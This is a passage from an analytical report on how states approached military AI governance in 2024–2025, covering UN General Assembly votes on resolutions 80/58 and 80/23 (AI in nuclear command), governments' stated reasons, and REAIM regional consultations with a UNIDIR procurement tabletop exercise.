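| Resolution | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| 80/58 (2025) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |

The resolution gained eight votes in the full Assembly in 2025, but more states voted than in 2024, and the number of opponents rose from two to five as the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea. The gain therefore does not show that the resolution had become less contentious. Argentina, which had not abstained in committee in 2024, abstained in 2025, while Ethiopia moved from abstaining to voting in favour.

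Burundi was the only opponent without nuclear weapons. The other five nuclear-armed states, China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, all voted in favour. China also supported the paragraphs that set up the Geneva meeting. These votes were consistent with its statement at The Hague that it wanted countries to work through the UN. Neither Israel nor Burundi explained its vote in the committee that morning, although Israel explained its votes on two other drafts.

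### Why the United States changed its vote

The American delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". She said the resolution could lead to a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology and American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. She also rejected any reference to human rights law, and called the United States "the gold standard" for the use of AI, saying its military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

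The objection to human rights law cannot explain the change by itself, because the United States had voted for resolution 79/239, which included that body of law. India had the same objection in 2025 but abstained on the two paragraphs concerned and voted for the rest. The new meeting may have mattered more, since it was the main addition to the text. But three days of informal talks with no power to make decisions do not amount to centralised control, and no General Assembly resolution could impose such control on a government.

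The American argument makes more sense as a worry about what the meeting could lead to. Guterres had publicly recommended a dedicated process, some states wanted that process to end in a treaty, and the sponsors described the exchanges as one step among several. A government that opposed the likely outcome had a reason to object early. Klare links the vote to Trump's call for American victory in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their most advanced models. The change of administration best explains the change of vote, since the American delegate herself presented the new position as the administration's policy.

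The policy was specific to AI. On the same morning, the United States joined a consensus to endorse a permanent UN mechanism on the security of information and communications technologies, criticizing only its cost and references to gender and development goals. Conference services alone for that mechanism would cost an estimated $467,000 in 2026, six times the whole budget of the Geneva exchange. But the mechanism works by consensus, which Iran's delegate welcomed, so any government can block a decision it opposes. The Assembly could pass another military AI resolution each year over American opposition.

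The delegate added that the United States would welcome talks on military AI outside the UN. By then, however, its working groups for endorsers of the American declaration had stopped meeting.

### Russia's case for the existing bodies

Russia also voted against both resolutions. Its delegate criticised the 2025 draft as an attempt to promote "an exclusively Western approach". He objected to the requirements that military AI be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, which he said did not exist in humanitarian law and lacked consensus. He thought the sponsors exaggerated the risks, arguing that AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation. He also opposed the references to REAIM, which he considered unrepresentative, and to the participation of companies and civil society.

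He also objected to the venue on practical grounds, arguing that the Disarmament Commission already had an agenda item on emerging technologies and could hold the same informal discussion at no extra cost. The draft did not specify how the Geneva talks would be structured, what status the final report would have or who would approve it. He feared a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where, he said, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions. Belarus made a similar argument and suggested the CCW's expert group, as well as the Disarmament Commission, as a possible venue.

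Russia applied the same reasoning to disarmament in general that afternoon. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the existing UN disarmament bodies were on the whole optimal. He said agreements were lacking because Western governments refused to engage in respectful dialogue, not because there were too few forums.

Some of this criticism had support beyond Russia's allies. Mexico voted for the resolution but shared the complaint about "responsible use", and described some of the exchanges the sponsors praised as talks between small groups of like-minded countries. The charge that the whole approach was Western is harder to defend, because China, Cuba, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa voted in favour.

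The existing bodies also have serious weaknesses. In their written views, some states argued that the CCW's expert group was the wrong place for military AI, because its mandate covers only autonomous weapons and many countries are not parties to the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament has hardly functioned for years. New Zealand's delegate complained that its strict consensus rule, which applies even to procedure, had stopped it from negotiating agreements, and that some states used the rule to keep observers out. The Disarmament Commission is open to every UN member, so it is the best of Russia's alternatives. But it too has adopted its recommendations by consensus, which would let Russia block any it disliked.

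### The sponsors' reply

The sponsors spoke before either opponent and had evidently heard the objections in their consultations. The Dutch delegate said the text proposed a gradual process because some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," he told the committee, adding that states should define it together as their understanding grew. He said the draft had 63 co-sponsors and a core group of governments from several regions. Egypt belonged to the core group but still wanted stronger language on human control, which suggests that the sponsors had not recruited only governments that agreed with them.

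South Korea's delegate argued that the First Committee, as the UN body responsible for disarmament and international peace, had an important role to play. He cited the Security Council's high-level open debate on AI, which his government had convened in September 2025 with about 80 states taking part. The turnout showed that many governments wanted to discuss AI at the UN, but the debate could not settle which UN body should deal with it.

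Leaving the endpoint open helped the sponsors win votes, because governments that wanted a treaty could treat the Geneva meeting as preparation for one, while those that opposed new law could treat it as only a discussion. It also gave Washington grounds for suspicion, because the sponsors could not rule out eventual regulation without losing some of their supporters. They could have met Russia's procedural complaint more easily by stating how the meeting would be run. Their text did provide for one result, a factual summary that the Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write for the First Committee's session in autumn 2026.

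## The second regional consultations, 2025

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held a second round of five regional consultations between May and December 2025, before the summit that Spain was to host in A Coruña. The UN was taking up military AI in the same months, so many governments had two processes to follow. Afina attended all five meetings for UNIDIR, as she had in 2024, and gives the fullest account of them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

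| Region | Place and dates | Host or co-host | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | South Korea | About 40 officials from 12 countries |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | France | – |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | Pakistan | 17 states |
| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | Kenya | 17 African countries |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands | – |

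When the Seoul meeting opened, the hosts still planned to hold the summit on 11 and 12 September 2025, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They later moved it to February 2026, so Latin American and Caribbean governments met almost three months after the original date and eight weeks before the new one.

The Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *CS Defence Opens 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations* (2025) lists the African countries that attended the Nairobi consultation. All thirteen that took part in 2024 returned, and Malawi, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Zambia joined them. Participants did not always support the hosts' wider plans. Burundi attended both years, but ten weeks after the second meeting it voted in the First Committee against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. The United States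 joined the Geneva consultation in June and voted against the same resolution in November, though both choices fit its stated preference for talks outside the UN.

Attendance at the two Asian meetings is less clear. Radio Pakistan's *Foreign Secretary inaugurates regional consultations on responsible AI in military domain* (2025) mentions 17 states from West, Central and South Asia without naming them, and the South Korean ministry did not name the twelve states it reported. Neither account shows whether India, which attended the 2024 meeting in Singapore, attended either meeting.

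### Themes, round tables and anonymous views

The organisers gave every meeting the same three themes. Under the first, governments described their national policies and practices, including how far their armed forces already used AI. Under the second, they looked back at REAIM and explained why they had or had not endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint for Action. Under the third, they said what they wanted from the next summit and how REAIM should relate to the UN. Spain used the Nairobi meeting to present its own aims. It wanted the summit to establish permanently that humans keep responsibility and control, especially over critical decisions such as the use of force, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Curtain Comes Down on 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations* (2025).

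UNIDIR designed and ran the sessions as the hosts' "knowledge partner". In Seoul, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York it also led a separate one-day round table for companies, academics and civil society groups from the region, which officials could attend. In Geneva, outsiders joined parts of the main meeting instead. South Korea and Spain paid for Afina's study, and UNIDIR (2026) notes that the institute had advised successive REAIM hosts since before 2023. Her report still lists many complaints about REAIM, and given these ties, they carry more weight than its praise. UNIDIR released the report at the summit, which left delegations little time to use it there.

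As in 2024, Afina rarely names a government, so readers cannot tell how many governments held a view or whether any of them had nuclear weapons. In the chapter on the round tables, "participants" can be officials, company staff or academics, and only the officials could speak for a state. Some officials admitted that invitations sent to two ministries of the same government had set them against each other.

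### A purchase in two months

At each consultation UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a fictional situation in assigned roles. State delegations did this together with selected people from industry, academia and civil society. They played officials of a country in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems:

- The first was an electronic warfare system that would disrupt the adversary's radio, infrared and radar signals.
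- The second was a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that would navigate by themselves and track the adversary's illicit trade. In Seoul the vehicles were boats or submersibles, and elsewhere they were aircraft.
- The third was a decision-support system, an upgrade to battle-management software that would help commanders with decisions including the use of force.

UNIDIR chose the short deadline because armed forces increasingly want AI quickly, which can conflict with careful checking. It also wrote ten possible safeguards for the purchase contracts. Participants discussed these in groups, and then each person voted for their top three for each system. UNIDIR deliberately made some of the safeguards conflict. For example, a buyer that takes over all maintenance cannot easily hold the supplier responsible for keeping the system reliable.

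Attendance varied, so Afina converted the votes into shares:

vote share = (votes for a safeguard in a region ÷ all votes cast in that region for that system) × 100.

If people spread their votes evenly, each safeguard would get 10%. The highest possible share is 33.3%, because each person had three votes to give to three different safeguards. Multiplying a share by three therefore gives the approximate proportion of people who chose that safeguard. These are the shares for the decision-support system:

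| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Regular performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Audits by an independent third party | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
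| Buyer takes over decommissioning | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Access to training data and test records | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Digital forensics after an incident | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Supplier must keep the system reliable | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Supplier must disclose new vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Backdoor for the supplier to monitor the system | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

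In every region, about half the participants chose legal reviews for this system. They explained that software that advises on the use of force affects how a commander applies humanitarian law, and could harm civilians. In Islamabad, legal reviews rose from 3.0% for the electronic warfare system to 17.6% for this one. In the European and North American group, they fell from 23.3% to 16.1%.

Participants cared most about how the swarm would behave in use. Reliability received the most votes in every region except Latin America and the Caribbean, where a quarter of the votes went to legal reviews. Regular performance reviews received between 15.6% and 18.5% of the votes in every region.

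Afina's summary of the electronic warfare vote overstates the agreement between regions. She writes that three safeguards (access to training data and test records, control of maintenance, and reliability) together took a substantial share of the vote in every region. They took 53.3% in Africa and 48.5% in West Asia and the Middle East, but only 23.3% in Europe and North America, which is less than the 30% any three safeguards would get if votes were spread evenly.

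The regions differed most clearly over who should maintain a system after delivery. In Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East, support for handing all maintenance to the buyer was between 12% and 17% for each of the three systems, compared with about 3% in Europe and North America. Some participants in Islamabad said that government agencies did much of the research and development in their region, and that the state had to keep authority over its data. They also feared foreign interference in systems used near sensitive borders. But most people who wanted a full handover, whatever their region, admitted that their countries lacked the staff to maintain such advanced technology.

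Independent audits had the opposite pattern, doing best in Europe and North America, although even there they got only 3.1% for the swarm. Participants elsewhere saw that an auditor could supply expertise they lacked, but worried about secrecy. Some proposed vetting the auditor or giving the task to a parliamentary body.

### What about 117 people can show

Afina does not give the number of votes, but it can be roughly estimated from the percentages. For the decision-support system, the smallest totals that fit are 129 votes in Nairobi, 95 in Seoul, 68 in Islamabad, 31 in Geneva and 27 in New York. At three votes per person, that is about 43, 32, 23, 10 and 9 people, or about 117 in total. The European and North American column adds up to only 93.4%, so about two votes seem to be missing from the published table.

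With groups this small, many of the differences mean little. Legal reviews got 18.5% in New York and 17.1% in Nairobi, but one different vote in New York would have reversed the order. A single vote there was worth 3.7 percentage points, almost five times as much as in Nairobi. Afina states that her method gives each participant's vote equal weight. This is true within a region, but when regions are compared, each person in a small group has more weight.

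The participants were also officials and experts who had accepted an invitation, rather than a random sample, and they had discussed the safeguards together before voting. Nine people cannot represent a region of 33 states, and Afina warns that the shares do not represent regional positions. A difference that recurs for all three systems, such as the one over maintenance, is a better guide than any single figure. But because the same people voted each time, it shows only that their own views were consistent, and their governments may not share them.

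None of the ten safeguards concerned human control or operator training, so the exercise also cannot show how participants would have ranked either against a legal review. A low score may mean only that a safeguard seemed less urgent to participants when they had two months to make a purchase.

In the second part of the exercise, which the Geneva meeting skipped for lack of time, participants reviewed a case in which an AI system had worked as intended but still had unwanted consequences. They then considered a malfunction. Their proposals included suspending the system at once, sending in a forensic team, and barring it from zones around protected sites. Several proposals concerned the commander's screen. Participants said it should display estimates of civilian harm, and that if it gives a "success rate", the user must know how the software defines success. Buyers from poorer countries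 added that they may have no effective way to claim against a foreign supplier unless the contract specifies who is liable after the sale.

### Nuclear escalation and the Latin American objection

The Islamabad meeting took place a month after the fighting between India and Pakistan. According to Radio Pakistan, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Amna Baloch, told the opening session that South Asia had seen the first use of autonomous weapon capabilities "in a nuclear environment" and that this was shortening the time for decisions in a crisis. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* quotes a similar statement by the country's defence minister that September. He said one nuclear-armed state had attacked another with autonomous munitions and fast "dual-capable" cruise missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

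Some governments at the Islamabad consultation shared this concern. Afina reports that they feared AI could speed up a conventional conflict until one side used nuclear weapons, and that they wanted confidence-building measures because trust in South Asia was so low. However, Pakistan had been a party to the fighting, and a supersonic missile fired by a neighbour leaves very little time to respond whether or not AI guides it. Participants in the round tables also said that AI-driven capabilities had helped speed up the escalation, but Afina gives no example.

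The round tables examined nuclear command in more detail. Participants wanted governments to consider every use of AI in NC3, including surveillance and the early warning that feeds into decisions. They were particularly worried that an adversary could corrupt a system's data through a silent cyber operation before anyone switched the system on, and that operators might have no way to verify the data. Participants concluded that the human element mattered most and that AI should have no authority to make decisions, but this conclusion does not address the danger of corrupted data in a warning system.

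They also called for verification and for neutral places to talk, but Afina records no proposal for how verification would work. Some saw the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control as "low-hanging fruit", an easy commitment that other nuclear-armed states could join later.

Several Latin American and Caribbean governments did not want REAIM to make this kind of statement about nuclear weapons. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, where states have renounced these weapons by treaty, and many of them also supported the TPNW. They feared that the Blueprint's sentence on human control could legitimise nuclear weapons, despite its closing reference to a world free of them. Some representatives of other regions saw REAIM as a possible informal place to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. They thought progress would be relatively easy, for example through dialogue and regional confidence-building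 measures.

Countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer in a nuclear war started by a false alarm, so they benefit if nuclear-armed states keep people in control of the weapons. But those states can do so without other countries endorsing a text, and the Latin American governments believed that endorsing one would weaken the norm against possessing nuclear weapons, which their region had spent decades building. Some participants proposed that future REAIM texts explicitly acknowledge these concerns.

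### Lethality as an "opportunity"

Governments, again mostly from Latin America and the Caribbean, also objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity" of military AI. They welcomed AI for logistics, recruitment, humanitarian aid, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians. But they argued that making armed forces better at killing does not make a technology "responsible", and that international talks should not encourage the use of force. They wanted the discussions to focus on risks.

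Other governments took nearly the opposite view, that developing and using military AI was itself responsible given how wars are now fought, provided that states respected international law. A government that expects an attack may well think it irresponsible to leave its soldiers with slower defences than the enemy's. In a region where wars between states are rare, buying faster defences looks like an unnecessary step towards more violence. The disagreement is about whether the talks should restrain military AI or help states adopt it well, so better drafting cannot settle it. Governments on both sides asked REAIM's hosts to say which they intended.

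### Armed groups, absent islands and the ASEAN statement

African participants were most worried about armed groups obtaining AI. Governments in all regions shared the worry and reported that such groups were already using AI for logistics, financing and disinformation as well as in combat. Many thought that civil wars threatened their security more than wars between states did. Round-table participants considered remedies such as agreements that bind the end user, technical means of tracing a system after its sale, and licences graded by risk. These would work best for finished products from identifiable suppliers. Free, open-source models are harder to control, and participants noted that developing countries depend on them for affordable access. A strict rule against proliferation could therefore hurt the governments that had asked for it.

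African participants also wanted measures of AI readiness that accounted for local data and values, and an approach that began with the communities a system might harm. They thought general international norms might conflict with local customs.

In the Asia-Pacific, participants complained that some subregions were still under-represented, especially the Pacific islands. The consultations could do little about this, since the Seoul meeting of 12 countries had limited room for small island states. Research institutes and regional bodies were short of money and relied partly on philanthropy, and some participants thought too few people in the region knew enough about the subject to see it as urgent.

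Participants in Seoul cited a joint statement on AI that the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had issued when they met in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February (ASEAN, 2025). The ministers noted that their armed forces were already adopting AI. They listed greater precision among its benefits, and an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among its risks. They committed to promote accountable and responsible use, help one another close gaps in technology, cooperate through ASEAN's existing cyber defence bodies, and encourage expert groups that include outside powers to discuss AI.

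The first commitment includes the principle, also in the Blueprint, that states can never transfer accountability and responsibility to machines. Human judgement and control over the use of force appear only in the preamble, as an example of safeguards the ministers recognised as necessary. Like the Call to Action, the statement therefore commits states to accountability for decisions but not to having people make them. It does not mention nuclear command.

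Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had not endorsed the REAIM Blueprint by January 2025, yet a month later their defence ministers adopted a statement that contained several of its principles and used the word "responsible". Malaysia hosted the meeting, five months after its representative had warned in Seoul that the definition of responsible AI could be "highly political". The ministers cited General Assembly resolution 79/239 and the Pact for the Future but not REAIM. The four governments evidently had no objection to the general principles. They may have disliked the Blueprint's nuclear sentence or other details, or preferred to state the principles through organisations they belonged to.

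### Why governments endorsed the earlier texts, or did not

States that had endorsed the Call to Action or the Blueprint told Afina they had done so because they agreed with the content, particularly on legal compliance and capacity-building, and valued a forum where officials could talk informally with companies. African governments also welcomed the attention to armed groups. Having a national policy on military AI mattered a great deal too, because a government with one could compare the text with it and decide, while a government without one often felt that it could not sign anything yet.

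Some governments that stayed out objected to the substance of the texts, including the nuclear wording. They thought the texts paid too little attention to the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, or did not specify which kinds of human involvement were acceptable. Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Some participants considered the initiative Western-led and suspected double standards. Others pointed out that a voluntary text sets the same expectations for countries that build advanced AI as for those that buy it, and lets each decide how much to do.

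Many obstacles were administrative, however. Some delegations had commented on drafts of the Blueprint online, but a few first saw the text at the summit, too late to get clearance from several ministries at home. In some capitals no office was responsible for military AI. Officials changed posts and took their knowledge with them, and REAIM had no permanent contact point to brief their successors. Delegates also mentioned visa problems and the reliance on English. Many governments that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations.

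An endorsement count therefore does not distinguish governments that rejected a text from governments that ran out of time. Circulating drafts earlier and setting up a permanent secretariat could lead the second group to endorse, but would not change the minds of governments that objected to the nuclear sentence. Earlier circulation can also make the host's work harder, because comments from more governments are harder to reconcile.

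Participants also credited REAIM with some practical influence. They attributed the many African national strategies dealing with AI that dated from 2024 and 2025 to the 2024 consultations. The timing fits, but governments everywhere were writing AI strategies in those years, and the African Union adopted a continental one in 2024. Several governments said that the REAIM texts had informed their legal reviews of new weapons or their guidelines for the armed forces. These reports are better evidence of influence, although Afina does not name the governments.

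### The preference for the United Nations

Many governments in several regions doubted that a forum outside the UN was the right place for talks between states. They said that all members can take part at the UN and know the procedure in advance. Some asked how REAIM's hosts decide whom to invite. Small foreign ministries also lack the money and staff to follow two sets of talks, and many would prioritize the First Committee. Some governments worried that texts written outside the UN would still shape their international commitments.

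Pakistan's position shows that a state can hold this preference and still support REAIM. Pakistan had endorsed the Blueprint and was co-hosting a consultation, but Baloch said in Islamabad that global governance must stay anchored in the UN, with REAIM as a valuable complement, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Foreign Secretary emphasizes need for principle-guided AI development*. In its written views for the Secretary-General, Pakistan also acknowledged the value of initiatives outside the UN but proposed a central role for "the UN machinery".

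The argument for keeping REAIM is that it does some things better than the UN. Governments in every region valued the chance to directly question the companies that build the systems. Some also felt that defence officials had been left out of the talks and wanted more contact between armed forces. A few argued that certain topics were too sensitive for diplomats and should be discussed only by the military. A number of participants therefore suggested that states negotiate at the UN, while REAIM helps them put agreed principles into practice. Proposals included a collection of good practices, guidance for buyers and a written long-term strategy for REAIM.

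Participants disagreed on what this meant for the A Coruña text. Some wanted it to stay general, and others wanted enough detail to guide national policy. Governments that disliked the hosts' choice could only decline to endorse the text. In the General Assembly, by contrast, any member can propose its own draft resolution, including one on nuclear command.

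## The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025

Mexico submitted a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly in October 2025, together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Mexico had been consulting other governments on the draft since July. Klare describes the text, which became resolution 80/23, as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks. The United Nations' catalogue record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten governments that joined later: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. All sixteen except Austria, Ireland and Malta belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the six original sponsors are parties to the TPNW. They therefore wanted a text that put conditions on nuclear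 command without seeming to accept nuclear weapons.

Mexico's delegate introduced the draft on 30 October. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate asked governments to read the draft in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament. The delegate also stressed that it would have no budgetary implications and created no new mechanism or process. By contrast, the Dutch and South Korean draft on military AI, which the committee considered a week later, needed money for a meeting.

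### The preamble

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has nine preambular paragraphs giving the Assembly's reasons and four operative paragraphs containing its demands and decisions. The Assembly begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can absolutely guarantee that nobody will use them. It recalls that its tenth special session asked all states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. It calls for urgent measures to reduce the risk of nuclear use but insists that these are no substitute for disarmament.

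Mexico's resolution uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times in two pages. The repetition seems meant to reassure governments that fear a text on human control will legitimise the weapons. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments raised that objection to REAIM's sentence on nuclear weapons at the New York consultation, a week after the Assembly adopted the resolution.

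The Assembly next observes that states are adding AI to weapons and to the systems that support military operations, and takes note of resolution 79/239. It does not mention REAIM, although 61 states had endorsed a sentence on AI in nuclear command at the REAIM summit in Seoul.

Two paragraphs then describe the risks. AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control and oversight, and give decision-makers a distorted view of the situation and less time to act, particularly at the most sensitive stages, such as the decision to launch. AI systems can also malfunction, intruders can exploit them, and some produce "hallucinations" (fluent but false outputs). The Assembly warns that such faults could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

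The sixth preambular paragraph, on technical faults, is loosely drafted. It describes "automation biases" as affecting training data and the design of algorithms, but automation bias is a habit of the people who use a system. Switzerland's delegate explained other doubts about the paragraph after the vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate thought it confused general digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

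The Assembly also takes note of earlier commitments by nuclear-armed states. These include the Lima statement by China and the United States, after which the Assembly urges "other similar explicit declarations", and the long-standing policy of France and the United Kingdom of maintaining human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions. The United States joined them in making this broader commitment in 2022, but the resolution mentions only its narrower commitment in the Lima statement. Mexico's delegate did not explain the omission when introducing the draft.

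In the ninth paragraph, the Assembly suggests that AI could improve the verification, transparency and accountability of nuclear disarmament, and that states should explore this fully. It adds that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help to reduce risks in support of disarmament. The paragraph does not mention the benefits that nuclear-armed states hope to gain from AI in their own command systems, such as earlier confirmation that an alarm is false.

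### The four operative paragraphs

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that people maintain "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those with AI. "Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only make recommendations to governments. The paragraph names no country, so the demand applies to all nine nuclear-armed states. The Assembly does not define control or oversight, or specify how much of either is enough.

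In the second, more specific paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies and doctrines containing two assurances: that any nuclear command system with AI will remain under human control and oversight, and that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the ...". The policies should also "operationalise" these assurances, which means turning them into procedures. Governments would then report to relevant forums voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so each could withhold whatever it considered sensitive.

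It is uncertain which governments this covers. The NPT uses "nuclear-weapon States" only for the five it recognises. If the Assembly meant the same, it asked nothing here of India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. But India and North Korea each called themselves a nuclear-weapon state in the committee on 30 October, so they would have little ground to object if others counted them among the states covered.

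In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed by the existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums. It does not assign the task to any one of them or set a deadline. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it was too vague about how this work should proceed.

Finally, the Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which was to open in September 2026. This guarantees only that governments can speak on the subject and propose another text. Mennesson and Harjani's paper for RSIS is therefore generous in saying that the resolution established a key platform for dialogue on the role of people in nuclear command.

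### The votes

The committee voted on the afternoon of Friday, 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) includes the vote in its transcript for that day, and France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered after the vote, bears the same date. The date is easy to confuse with 3 November, when several governments explained their votes, and 6 November, when the committee voted on the other military AI draft.

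The result was 115 in favour and 8 against, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial in Reaching Critical Will's newsletter (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The additional vote against came from the Central African Republic.

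Before voting on the whole draft, the committee voted separately on two paragraphs. It kept the passage on technical faults by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, and the agenda item by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Both received fewer votes in favour than the whole draft, partly because at least 16 fewer delegations took part in each vote. As a share of those taking part, support was 63% for the passage on faults, 67% for the agenda item and 69% for the whole draft. Nobody asked for a separate vote on the demand for human control, so the record does not show whether any government would have voted against that demand by itself.

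None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution; six voted against it and three abstained. On the same day, however, five of the nine supported resolution 80/58, which deals with military AI in general.

| State | Resolution 80/23 | Resolution 80/58 | Main reason given for its vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | In favour | Too much emphasis on risk, and nuclear command is sensitive |
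| France | Against | In favour | Too little about the benefits of AI |
| India | Abstained | In favour | No shared concepts, and AI as a whole should not be stigmatised |
| Israel | Against | Against | None in its statements on the nuclear drafts |
| North Korea | Against | Against | None in its statement on the nuclear drafts |
| Pakistan | Abstained | In favour | Too narrow, and states differ in what they publish |
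| Russia | Against | Against | Premature, and mainly a matter for nuclear-armed states |
| United Kingdom | Against | In favour | Too little about the benefits of AI |
| United States | Against | Against | Too little about the benefits of AI |

Allies of the nuclear-armed states were divided. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only NATO members to vote against. Australia and Japan both rely on American nuclear protection, but Australia supported the draft and Japan abstained. Thirteen of the sixteen sponsors belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, as do New Zealand and Zimbabwe, which announced votes in favour. But the three opponents without nuclear weapons, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, also lie in areas covered by nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties. Argentina, which had warned the Secretary-General earlier in the year against premature rules, spoke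 after the vote on 31 October, but only about another draft.

In the full Assembly, resolution 80/58 on military AI received 49 more votes in favour than resolution 80/23 on nuclear command. It had 39 fewer abstentions and 4 fewer votes against, and 6 more states took part. The difference comes mostly from governments that would support talks on military AI but would not take a position on nuclear command, among them China, India and Pakistan. In committee, Iran supported the nuclear draft and abstained on the general one. Its concern about developing countries' access to technology hardly applies to a text aimed at states with nuclear weapons.

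Governments that had helped organise REAIM were divided too. The United Kingdom, a co-host of the Seoul summit, and France, which co-hosted the Geneva consultation in June 2025, voted against. Pakistan, which hosted the Islamabad consultation the same month, abstained. Chile and Costa Rica, which co-hosted the Santiago consultation in 2024, co-sponsored Mexico's draft.

### The reasons governments gave

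Russia made the most detailed case against the draft, on the day before the vote. Its delegate said that it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability as a whole, and that such extremely sensitive matters should be discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the initiative premature, arguing that governments had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

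The point about definitions is sound, and India and Switzerland, which voted differently, made similar points. The lack of definitions is less clearly a reason to vote against the resolution, since the Assembly also called in it for states to develop common understandings. Russia's other argument would leave most of the world out of the discussion. Governments without nuclear weapons know little about how these command systems work, but a false alarm could harm their citizens too.

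France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, addressed the resolution in three sentences of a long statement on the nuclear drafts. It said the three governments could not support the resolution because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their 2022 commitment to human control and involvement. On 3 November, the American delegate referred back to this statement and gave no separate reason.

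China's delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft, but said that some paragraphs unduly emphasised the security risks of military AI and that the text touched on sensitive matters, including nuclear command, without addressing the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states in particular. China therefore abstained on the whole draft and on both of the separate paragraphs, even though the preamble quotes its own promise. China may also have been concerned that Mexico's draft asked governments to publish their doctrines. In explaining its vote on a different text, Japan's annual disarmament resolution, it argued that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances, rather than become a uniform standard.

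India acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and declared that people would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Lima sentence, this declaration covers only the decision itself. India abstained because the subject was complex and governments lacked a common understanding of the main concepts. It also thought AI could improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Depp had found no Indian statement on human control as of March 2024, so India's explanation of its abstention put on the UN's record a position that had been hard to find.

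Pakistan also told the committee that only humans should decide on nuclear use. It voted for both paragraphs that were put to separate votes, so unlike China, it supported keeping the subject on the agenda. It abstained on the draft as a whole because it considered the text too narrow. Its delegate argued that in regions with nuclear weapons, AI-enabled decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems could cause escalation even when used outside nuclear command. The delegate added that the draft overlooked differences in what nuclear-armed states disclose about their systems.

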